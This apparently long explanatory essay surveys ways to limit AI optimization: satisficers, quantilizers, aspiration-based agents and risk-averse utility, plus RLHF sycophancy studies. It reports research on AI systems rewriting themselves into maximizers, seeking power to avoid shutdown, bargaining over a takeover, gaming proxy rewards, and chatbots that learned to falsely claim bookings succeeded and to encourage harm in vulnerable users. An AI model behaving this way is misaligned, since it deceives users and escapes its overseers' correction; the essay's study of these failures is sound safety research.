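*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a more general version of the problem. Here a satisficer accepts any plan whose *expected* utility reaches a set level. If the target is nine paperclips, a 90% chance of having made ten is enough. Turning itself into a maximizer will usually qualify, since a maximizer with the same utility function gets at least as much expected utility as a satisficer. This may even be the easiest plan for a machine that can rewrite its own code, because the maximizer then works out the details. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers manage to ban every variant of this plan.

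The title claims more than the argument shows. As one reader replied, a satisficer that already expects to reach its target gains nothing by becoming a maximizer, so the argument shows only that it has no reason *not* to become one. Another reader gave a case where a satisficer does have a reason to change. Sally, who is satisfied with an expected nine paperclips, enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and gets ten if she refuses. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she can reach her target only by becoming one.

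Sally could avoid the change by choosing a whole plan at the start and sticking to it, but in this game the only plan that reaches her target is the maximizer's. An agent that never touches its own code could still build a separate maximizer, which would keep running after the satisficer reached its target. Today's feeds don't decide to rewrite themselves, so the argument applies to them only loosely. The closest case is a feed in which a ranking system maximizes and a "good enough" check then accepts whatever it delivers.

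A commenter on the post asked what a satisficer does when it has two ways to reach its goal, which the definition doesn't specify. Armstrong later made this his main objection in *Satisficers' undefined behaviour* (2015), because a satisficer might do many things on the way to an easy target, and becoming a maximizer is only one of them.

Readers suggested two repairs. The first is to cap the score, so that the agent gets no credit for a tenth paperclip. This rules out some absurd gambles. Armstrong's original satisficer would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because its expected value is ten, while an agent with capped scores would much prefer nine paperclips for certain. But the capped agent is still a maximizer. It can always make itself slightly more certain of having nine, and Armstrong pictured it obsessively counting them.

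The other repair adds an upper limit to the target, so that the agent is satisfied only if the expected number of paperclips is, for example, between 8 and 11. Turning into a paperclip maximizer would overshoot, so the agent has a reason to stay as it is. Armstrong developed a doubly bounded design along these lines in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017). This design resolves the objection in the title of the 2011 post, but the agent's behaviour inside the window is still undefined. The gamble with 10¹⁰¹ paperclips falls inside the window because its average is ten.

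### Satisficers and power

An agent with a modest target may still seek power, meaning control over what happens later. Earlier theorems showed that optimal agents tend to keep their options open under most goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that this tendency doesn't require optimality. The agent only needs to be *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. A satisficer that picks at random among acceptable options meets this condition.

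For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach any of three others. Its goal makes exactly one of the four outcomes good enough. Under three of the four possible goals, the agent has to stay on to reach a good enough outcome. This is true even though the agent isn't maximizing anything, because staying on lets it reach more of the outcomes.

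The theorem is about the proportion of goals that favor avoiding shutdown, so a careful designer may still choose one of the minority for which shutting down is fine. Still, it suggests how a satisficing feed could go wrong. If the target is total watch time for a session, a user who leaves early ends the session below target, and nearly every way of reaching the target requires keeping them in the app. A target for each clip doesn't create this particular incentive.

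### Aiming for an exact amount

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig and hosted at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, tries to remove "more is better" from the goal altogether. The project states goals as *aspirations*, or ranges that certain quantities should fall into. For example, a climate-managing system might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. SatisfIA rejects satisficing because a satisficer still pushes an objective upward and only stops partway, which leaves it exposed to Goodhart's law.

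The simplest version gives the agent a target T for its expected total reward, and the agent aims to get exactly T on average. For each action it estimates Q, the total future reward to expect after taking that action. If no action has a Q equal to T, the agent picks one above and one below and randomizes, taking the higher one with probability

p = (T − Q_low) / (Q_high − Q_low)

The agent then needs a new target for the next step. The obvious method, subtracting the reward it has just received, can leave a target it cannot reach. Suppose T is 10 and the first step is equally likely to pay 15 or 1. After a 15, the agent would need −5 more, and if no later reward is negative, it finishes with 15. After a 1, it can collect exactly 9 and finish with 10. Its average is then 12.5 instead of 10. Heitzig's group devised *aspiration rescaling*, which passes on the target's relative position instead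 of an amount. If the target lies 40% of the way from the worst to the best result the agent can expect after its action, it aims 40% of the way up the range in whatever state comes next. That target is always feasible, and the results average out to T if the agent's estimates are right.

Many different plans can have the same average, and the project treats the freedom to choose among them as the main safety benefit. The agent works out which actions are compatible with its aspiration, then picks one using separate safety criteria, such as how much an action would change the world or how unusual it is.

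The choice among these criteria determines how the user fares, as the catalogue shows. Suppose the target is an average proxy score of 0.6. This rules out the pure maximizer, which scores 1.0. A feed of only useful items meets the target exactly and is worth +1 per item to the user, but so does a mixture of 43% compulsive items and 57% filler, which is worth about −2. A criterion that penalizes variation in the score would pick the useful items. A criterion that favours the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary catalogue sounds just as sensible, but it would pick a mixture with about 9% compulsive items, worth only 0.36.

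The group's first experiments, in 2023, built aspirations into Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns its Q estimates by trial and error. The deep version stores these estimates in a neural network. The results were promising in bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses among levers that pay different amounts and its choices don't affect what comes later. They were disappointing in two small grid worlds, a boat race and an empty room to cross. Subtracting rewards gave more stable results than rescaling, even though rescaling has stronger theoretical support.

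The difficulty came from inaccurate estimates. An ordinary Q-learner can be badly wrong about the amounts of reward as long as it ranks the best action first, but an agent that aims for an exact total needs the amounts to be accurate. In the bandit problem, the networks underestimated future rewards early in training, so the agents chose the highest-reward actions to reach their targets, and overshot. They later learned to compensate by avoiding reward near the end of each episode. Their averages were then about right, but they still acted like maximizers in the first part of every episode. A feed that behaved this way could meet a weekly watch-time target and still exploit people at the start of each week.

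Training separate networks for the upper and lower ends of the range helped. After a million steps, rescaling caught up with subtraction in the bandit problem and the boat race, though the method still performed poorly in the empty room. Heitzig then switched from learning to planning, where the agent starts with a good model of its world, which worked much better. But a recommender doesn't start with such a model, and the hard part is learning from behaviour how each person will respond.

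### Thresholds on everything but the main goal

Language-model researchers have also borrowed Simon's idea, but in a weaker form. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) describes SITAlign, which steers a model's answers as it produces them, without retraining. It maximizes one objective and requires only that the others reach a threshold. In a test on a standard safety dataset, SITAlign maximized helpfulness subject to a threshold on harmlessness. It met the threshold and beat the leading multi-objective method by 22.3% on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4.

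This is useful for balancing several aims, but it doesn't limit optimization of the main one. If flattery raises the helpfulness score, SITAlign will select for flattery as long as the harmlessness score stays high enough. In the catalogue, a threshold on a second measure would remove the compulsive items only if they scored poorly on it. The method therefore works only if someone can detect the harm, which satisficing on the main proxy was supposed to make unnecessary.

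### Diminishing returns

A smoother relative of "good enough" gives each additional unit less value than the one before, with no sharp cut-off. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to value resources such as money and computing power in this way. They recommend the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the system's wealth and α sets how quickly the returns diminish. With α at 0.01 per dollar, the system prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Utility can never exceed 1, so vast wealth is worth little more than a few hundred dollars.

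The purpose is to make a misaligned system cheap to bargain with. Suppose it estimates a 50% chance of taking over the world and a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. A system that values every dollar equally would demand about 98% of the universe's resources, because the payment has to make up for the 49% chance of a broken promise. With the utility function above, it would cooperate for about $394, the smallest payment for which 0.51 × u(payment) exceeds 0.50. The bargain fails if the system is nearly certain that a takeover would succeed. Too much risk aversion also backfires, because the system would prefer stealing a small sum with near certainty to waiting for a larger payment that might not come.

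Unlike a satisficer, such a system has well-defined preferences. In a reply to a reader, Forethought points out that this kind of risk aversion, unlike quantilizing, is compatible with maximizing expected utility. But the same feature makes it little help against proxy exploitation. Diminishing returns change how a system compares gambles, but not how it ranks guaranteed outcomes. A feed that applied this function to watch time would still rank a score of 1.0 above a score of 0.6, and would still show only compulsive clips.

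One advantage of this proposal over most of the designs here is that researchers have tried it on language models. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave as if they were always given the description. They compared this with training directly on worked examples of risky choices, then changed the format of the test, for instance by asking for a decision through a software tool. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of the reformatted risk tests, compared with 46% to 57% for the models trained on examples. On the two Gemma models, training on examples did as well or better.

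Training the models to the intended *degree* of risk aversion was harder. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down favourable gambles on every item that tested for this. All four models also began expressing a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which the training was not meant to teach. Dhoot and colleagues think such side effects need closer study because they could make risk-aversion training less desirable.

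## What does a quantilizer guarantee?

A satisficer may take any option that meets its threshold, so a designer cannot work out in advance how often it will take a harmful one. A quantilizer chooses at random under a rule that limits how often it takes any action to a fixed multiple of how often that action occurs in ordinary behaviour. This limit applies to harmful actions even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

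### Taylor's rule

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, introduced quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of that work, gives the example of a machine that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer in this job would start from a base distribution, such as the trades a person might make, weighted by how likely the person is to make them. It would then take three steps:

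1. Rank the actions by their expected proxy score.
2. Go down the ranking until the actions collected so far hold a fraction q of the base distribution's probability.
3. Pick one of those actions at random, in proportion to its base probability.

With q = 1, the system imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, its choice converges on the highest-scoring action that has any probability under the base distribution. The fraction q is a share of total probability, not of the number of actions, so a million strange trades that people almost never make can account for very little of the top tenth.

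Several actions may tie at the cut-off. Taylor's definition orders them arbitrarily, while *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) divides the leftover probability among them in proportion to how common they are. The catalogue of clips needs the second version because all items of one kind have the same score.

### A cap on every action

Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The actions above the cut-off hold at most a fraction q of the base probability. The quantilizer divides their probabilities by q, gives whatever remains to the actions at the cut-off, and gives nothing to the rest. No action can therefore gain by more than a factor of 1/q:

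Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning harm that the proxy misses, and suppose that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected hidden cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost under the base distribution

If a human trader would cause a crash on one day in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer would cause one on at most one day in ten thousand. The designer doesn't need to know what causes crashes, only that people in this job rarely cause them. A limit on KL divergence is looser because it restricts only an average over actions, so a rare action can still become vastly more common. Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed exploits rely on such increases, which a quantilizer prevents by capping how much more likely any action can become.

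The cap also addresses part of Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer. MIRI replies that maximizing can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If people in the base distribution almost never hand their decisions to a maximizer, the quantilizer will almost never do so either. But *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI's reply is stronger for jobs like stockbroking, where people seldom write new optimizers, than for machine-learning engineering, where they do so regularly.

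### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of any strategy whose expected hidden cost stays within 1/q times the base cost, whatever the hidden costs are.

To prove this, suppose a strategy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If the hidden cost fell entirely on that action, the strategy would break the limit. Every acceptable strategy must therefore keep each action at or below 1/q times its base probability. To get the highest proxy score under that cap, a strategy takes the highest-scoring action as often as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on.

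The result rests on these assumptions:

- The average hidden cost of the base distribution is low enough that 1/q times as much is tolerable.
- The hidden part of an action's value can be very bad, but it cannot be very good.
- The system makes one decision, or treats a whole course of action as one decision.
- The system can rank actions by their expected proxy score.
- Nobody knows where the hidden costs are, so the strategy has to be safe against the worst arrangement of them.

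A designer who knows more than the last assumption allows can do better. For example, if harmful items are probably at the very top of the ranking, the designer could discard the top as well as the bottom. In the invented catalogue, a feed that discarded the top 1% and chose from the next 60% would show only useful items. But discarding the top is a poor idea if the best actions are there. Taylor's theorem applies when the designer can't tell whether the top contains harmful actions or the best ones.

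### The catalogue at five settings

The original catalogue was 60% useful items, 39% filler and 1% compulsive items, with true values of +1, +0.2 and −5. The results below are for a quantilizer whose base distribution is random choice from this catalogue.

| q | Share of compulsive items | Average proxy score | True value per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.487 | 0.628 |
| 0.61 | 1.6% | 0.607 | 0.902 |
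| 0.5 | 2% | 0.608 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 1.0 | −5 |

The best setting, 0.61, removes all the filler and nothing else. At that setting, the quantilizer matches the satisficer that searched in random order with a threshold of 0.5. But a quantilizer chooses at random by definition, while a satisficer loses that randomness if its designer makes it search from the top down.

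Taylor's bound is exact here. The average harm to the user from compulsive items is 0.05 per item shown under random choice and 0.5 at q = 0.1, which is ten times as much. Below a q of about 0.16, the user would be better off with random clips. The proxy score rises at every step down the table, a property that *Embedded Agency* warns about. Lowering q seems to improve performance while it adds risk, up to a failure that may be sudden. Between q = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the proxy score rises by about 5%, while the value to the user falls by more than half.

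### When ordinary behaviour is already harmful

Now suppose that compulsive items make up 30% of the catalogue, useful items 60% and filler 10%. Random choice is already bad for the user, at −0.88 per item. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes all the compulsive items first, and they fill 60% of its choices. The true value falls to

0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × (−5) = −2.6

The guarantee still holds. The harm to the user from compulsive items has doubled from 1.5 to 3.0 per item shown, which is the most that q = 0.5 permits. The guarantee limits harm only relative to the base distribution, so it doesn't prevent manipulation that is already common, and that manipulation may become even more common.

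A quantilizer protects users well against a trick that nobody would ordinarily use, such as a strange sequence of words that happens to hold people's attention, but it offers little protection against cliffhangers, outrage and flattery if clip makers already rely on them. A platform could take its base distribution from everything people upload, from what its current ranking shows, or from what users pick when they search for themselves, and each choice permits a different amount of manipulation. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, and Taylor's theorems assume one is given.

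### Hidden benefits

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) showed how much the best guarantee depends on the seemingly harmless assumption that the hidden part of an action's value cannot be very good. Carey splits true value into the proxy score and a hidden remainder, which can be positive or negative. The designer knows only that people who demonstrate the task do tolerably well on the remainder, averaging at least −k. The best guarantee then depends on how high and how low the remainder can go.

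| Hidden remainder | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has an upper limit but may be terrible | A quantilizer |
| Has a lower limit but may be wonderful | Imitation or full optimization, depending on the numbers |
| Has no limit either way | Imitation, and nothing else has any guarantee |

A quantilizer can do badly in the last case because it discards most of the actions in the base distribution. For example, a feed might occasionally show a dull public health notice that nobody watches for long but that saves a life. The benefit of a few such notices might offset the harm of a few terrible clips, so the ordinary feed looks acceptable on average. The quantilizer drops the notices because of their low scores and shows the terrible clips more often. According to MIRI's summary, one known weakness of quantilizers is that they behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very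 high or very low expected utility.

If the remainder never exceeds some limit c, Carey's version of the guarantee is

average true value ≥ average proxy score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

with both averages taken over the quantilizer's choices. Applied to the original catalogue, this gives a sobering answer. If the proxy and true value share one scale, the hidden remainder is at most 0.4, for useful items, and it averages +0.141 under random choice, so k is −0.141. At q = 0.61 the formula guarantees a true value of only 0.58. Random choice delivers 0.628 for certain, and no smaller q has a better guarantee than that. A cautious designer who knew only these averages would therefore leave the feed random and miss the setting that actually yields 0.902.

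*When to use quantilization* (2019), a forum post by Carey, explains that departing from imitation is worthwhile only if some fairly common actions score much better than average. If the proxy barely distinguishes between common actions, moving away from the base distribution adds risk and gains almost nothing. Carey also doubts that the assumed upper limit holds for a fully autonomous system, whose actions could have enormous consequences, good or bad, and leaves open whether it is reasonable for narrower tasks. Choosing a video is a very narrow task, and one video can do a person only limited good, so the assumption seems fair for a single recommendation, though less so for years of them.

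Many other methods blend imitation with optimization by maximizing a weighted sum of the two. Carey points out that such a system tends to choose a single action every time. Where actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, the base distribution gives any exact action a probability of zero, so always choosing one action breaks the cap and the possible loss has no limit. The quantilizer stays within the cap by choosing its action at random.

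### Three games with a bad score

Carey then tested quantilizers in three simulated games, each altered so that the score given to the system differed from the real aim.

| Game | Real aim | Proxy | What the proxy optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Drive a car out of a valley to the finish quickly | Distance to the right at each moment | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
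| Hopper | Keep a simulated robot upright and moving forward | Forward lean at the ankle | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score points without a known trick | Points | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

Carey took the base distribution from recordings of people playing Mountain Car (901 attempts), Hopper (3,835) and Video Pinball (380). To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by proxy score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate that subset. The reported values of q ranged from 0.5 to 0.01. For comparison, an ordinary imitator learned from all the recordings, and a reinforcement-learning agent maximized the proxy.

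The quantilizers beat the proxy optimizer on the real aim in all three games, but they beat plain imitation only in Hopper. There, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while those with a larger q hardly improved on imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

The quantilizers did best in Hopper, which is not what the theory would have predicted. Taylor's guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, because it is the only game where the hidden remainder has an upper limit: the best a player can do about the trick is never to use it. Carey notes that the experiment also has errors the theorem leaves out, since the system is trained on a sample of human play rather than the full distribution, and its network only approximates a quantilizer. The samples can also be very small. The top 1% of the pinball recordings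 is about four games, which is little data for training a neural network.

Beating the optimizer is weak evidence for quantilizers, because Carey picked proxies that were easy to exploit. Imitation is a more informative comparison because it is safer and simpler, so a quantilizer is worth building only if it does better. The quantilizer clearly beat imitation in one of three games, which shows that it can but gives little idea of how often it would.

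### One decision or many

The factor of 1/q applies to each quantilized decision. Suppose a feed chooses twenty clips in a row and quantilizes each choice at q = 0.5. Each clip can be at most twice as likely as under random choice, but a particular sequence of twenty can be 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. The guarantee therefore offers almost no protection against harm that comes from the sequence as a whole, such as a gradual build-up that no single clip reveals.

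The guarantee still holds if each clip does its own damage regardless of the others. The total harm is then at most twice the ordinary total, however long the session lasts. A designer therefore needs to know whether the hidden harm comes from single items or from combinations of them. Taylor illustrated the danger of guessing wrong with a machine that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and eventually runs the resulting file as a program. Under the base distribution, buying and selling are equally likely, so no single trade is unusual, but the sequence of trades could spell out dangerous software.

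Quantilizing the whole session as one decision restores the original bound, because no sequence can then become more than twice as likely, but it loses most of the benefit. Almost every random session contains a similar mixture of clips, so the better half is not much better than the rest. In the original catalogue, choosing at random from the better half of all twenty-clip sessions raises the average proxy score from 0.487 to only about 0.51, and the true value from 0.628 to about 0.66. Quantilizing clip by clip at the same q raises the true value to 0.88.

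*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) helps develop a compromise between these two versions. It describes the world as a set of states that the system moves between, and assumes that any hidden harm depends on the state. The cap then limits the share of time the system spends in each state, relative to the share under the base policy. This lets the system plan ahead without multiplying the factor at every step. Kosoy proved that a computer can find the best such plan exactly in polynomial time (the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), so planning with the cap is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

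The approach requires a full description of the states and of how actions lead from one state to another. Each state must include everything that matters for harm. For a feed, that would mean tracking the viewer's habits and mood as well as the current clip, and a platform that could measure those reliably would have less need for a quantilizer.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied a related agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, where a few states display a falsely high reward. An agent that maximizes displayed reward may settle in one of these. The simplest version of their agent picks a state at random from those whose displayed reward is above a threshold, goes there and stays. If 100 states display at least 0.9, and five of them are false, with a true reward of zero, the agent's expected true reward once it arrives is still at least 0.95 × 0.9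 = 0.855. The agent may give up a lot of displayed reward this way and still often earn more true reward than a maximizer. A more general version covers worlds where the agent cannot earn reward by staying in one state, but its bound may be much weaker because the agent may spend much of its time travelling between good states.

### Language models as the base distribution

Language models make quantilizers look more practical to build, because they supply something close to a base distribution of human behaviour to sample from. The LessWrong reference page *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design, a judgement that now looks dated. Jermyn (2022) works through the use of language models in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. A designer would train a model on human writing, ask it to describe how a good person would carry out some task, draw many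 answers and keep one of the best.

The simplest version draws 1/q answers and returns the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling with n = 1/q, and it obeys the same cap because an answer can be returned only if at least one of the n draws produces it. A true quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a large batch. Both methods require scoring the answers, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that best-of-n is vulnerable to reward hacking when the scoring model is accurate only on typical answers.

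Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little, for two reasons. The first is the computation it requires. Choosing from the best thousandth of answers adds about ten bits of selection, and each further bit doubles the number of answers the developer must draw. A developer with that much computing power might do better to train a larger model.

Jermyn's second reason is that the top-ranked answers may include dangerous ones. A model of human writing can imitate an ordinary biologist, but also an exceptional biologist on the best day of their life, or a deceptive AI that pretends to be one. Answers from the deceptive AI are presumably very rare, but they would rank among the most impressive, so selecting hard for impressive plans makes them more likely to be chosen. Asking for a more capable author has a similar effect, since it replaces the base distribution with a riskier one before any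 selection. Jermyn argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful.

A reader replied that this criticism misses the purpose of quantilizers, which is to be safer than systems that search freely for a high score when the base distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. The same reader thought that an unsafe training distribution was the bigger worry, and that training a second model on the filtered answers might avoid most of the extra computation. This defence seems right, but it limits quantilizers to tasks where a good ordinary answer is nearly enough. Recommending a video or replying politely to a customer may be such a task, but Jermyn's example of solving quantum chemistry is not.

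When q is very small, drawing enough samples becomes impractical, so the system has to search for high-scoring actions directly. The search must still respect the cap, which is hard to train for because nobody can observe the hidden harms. One proposed solution adds a second model that bets on whether each action came from the system or from the base distribution, and penalizes the system when the bets succeed. This would limit only the departures from ordinary behaviour that the second model can detect.

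### A perfect optimizer with few bits

Another objection is that a quantilizer is in effect a perfect optimizer limited to a short message. In a long, fixed list of randomly drawn strategies, about one in every 2ⁿ belongs to the best 2⁻ⁿ of all strategies, so an optimizer needs only about n bits to name one of these. The converse is also roughly true if strategies with short descriptions are common enough, because the best n-bit strategy then makes up a large enough share of the total for the quantilizer to match it. On this view, anyone who would not trust a superintelligent machine that can output only twenty bits should not trust a quantilizer with q at one in a million.

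The equivalence covers only how well the two systems score, not what they do to achieve those scores. If the optimizer has to choose from a list of 2ⁿ actions drawn from the base distribution, no action becomes more than 2ⁿ times as likely as it was under that distribution, so Taylor's bound applies to the optimizer too. If it can use its bits to write any program, nothing keeps its behaviour close to ordinary. In the feed example, the first kind of optimizer picks from a thousand clips drawn at random from the catalogue, while the second can generate whatever clip holds the viewer longest.

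## Do limits on optimization stop language models from flattering and misleading users?

Chatbot developers already limit optimization in several ways, including KL penalties and best-of-n sampling. They also train their models partly on people's approval. A well-documented harm of training on approval is *sycophancy*, the tendency to affirm what a user says or believes even when it is false or unwise.

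### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

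The standard tests before release showed no problems, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

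User approval was part of both the training signal and the evidence for release, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to pass. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode is weaker evidence about limits on optimization, because OpenAI mainly blames the mix of signals, which made a worse proxy, and doesn't say how hard it optimized that mix. A tighter limit might have helped, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that it would have.

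### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots whose only reward was user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, these users talked to the chatbot and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

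| Setting | What won approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking with a broken tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice about a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
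| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

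Two remedies had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded to a deception that is harder to detect, steering users away from booking at all. Standard sycophancy tests often showed little change even in the most harmful models, and none when only 2% of users were susceptible.

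The users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They admit that the risky-advice setting is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce harmful strategies, but not how often real people would encounter them. Still, the result fits poorly with the hypothesis that manipulation takes more optimization to find than helpful behaviour, because the harmful strategies appeared within a few rounds of training in a model that had started out almost entirely well behaved. Similar training had the same effect on Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

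### Selecting for persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three studies in which 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after the conversation.

For some of these conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, which is best-of-n with persuasion as the proxy. On two open Llama models, this increased the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The smaller Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as that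 of a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their drafts varied less, so choosing among them made less difference.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Persuasion was associated with the number of checkable claims, and selection led the Llama models to make about one more claim per conversation. The loss of accuracy looks more like a by-product of making more claims, though the study can't rule out other explanations. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

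Jones and Bergen (2024) note in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that there may be no sharp line between rational persuasion and manipulation, for instance when a speaker selects facts to suit a case. Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion and accuracy, so their results don't show how much of the effect bypassed people's judgement, but they do show that mild selection can mislead people more often. Choosing the best of 12 drafts moves each reply at most 1.6 nats from the model's ordinary behaviour, by the usual bound.

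### The KL penalty

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a chatbot to score well on a reward model, usually with a KL penalty. If r(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀ the starting model and λ the optimization pressure, the training looks for the model π that maximizes

expected r(y) − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The exact solution has the same form as in Goldilocks' Law, an *exponentially tilted* version of the starting model:

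π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λ · r(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer that scores one point higher than another becomes e^λ times more likely relative to it. Real training only approximates this solution. In the catalogue of clips, this formula gave a true value of at most about 0.646 per item.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this solution to work out when training makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user believes something false, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree. Training then changes the share by

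p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(λ · r) among the answers that agree, and m₀ is the average among those that don't. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger. When the pressure is low, this happens if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. At high pressure, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough, even if correct answers score better on average.

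Suppose every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. If the starting model agrees half the time, training with a KL penalty at λ = 1 raises agreement to 73%. Doubling the strength of the penalty (λ = 0.5) still raises it to 62%. If the starting model agrees only 1% of the time, training at λ = 1 raises agreement to 2.7%. A KL penalty therefore protects users fairly well from flattery the starting model rarely produces, and much less well from flattery it already produces often. A stronger penalty makes the increase smaller, but can't bring agreement below its starting rate.

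The formula also helps explain why the chatbots in the therapy experiment treated a few users so differently. The tilt applies to each prompt separately, so a person who rewards harmful encouragement gets more of it, no matter how rare such people are. Average KL divergence would hide this, because a model that changed by 5 nats with 2% of its users and not at all with the rest would have an average of only 0.1 nats.

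Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep agreement with false beliefs from rising above its starting level. Among trained models that meet this condition, theirs has the smallest KL divergence from the model that ordinary training would produce. Across several models and datasets, they found that rewards commonly favoured agreement and that this bias predicted the direction in which behaviour drifted. But the correction requires someone to recognize when an answer agrees with a false belief, so unlike a plain limit on optimization, it can't work on harm that nobody detects. It also doesn't remove sycophancy that the starting model had.

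### Stopping early

Developers can also stop training before the model has moved far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect on the gold score as a KL penalty. But it is hard to know when to stop, and Wahi points out that waiting for the proxy to level off can be too late. Williams and colleagues evaluated the version of each chatbot with the highest user satisfaction, because a developer would probably choose that one. In their settings, the models chosen this way had learned to manipulate users.

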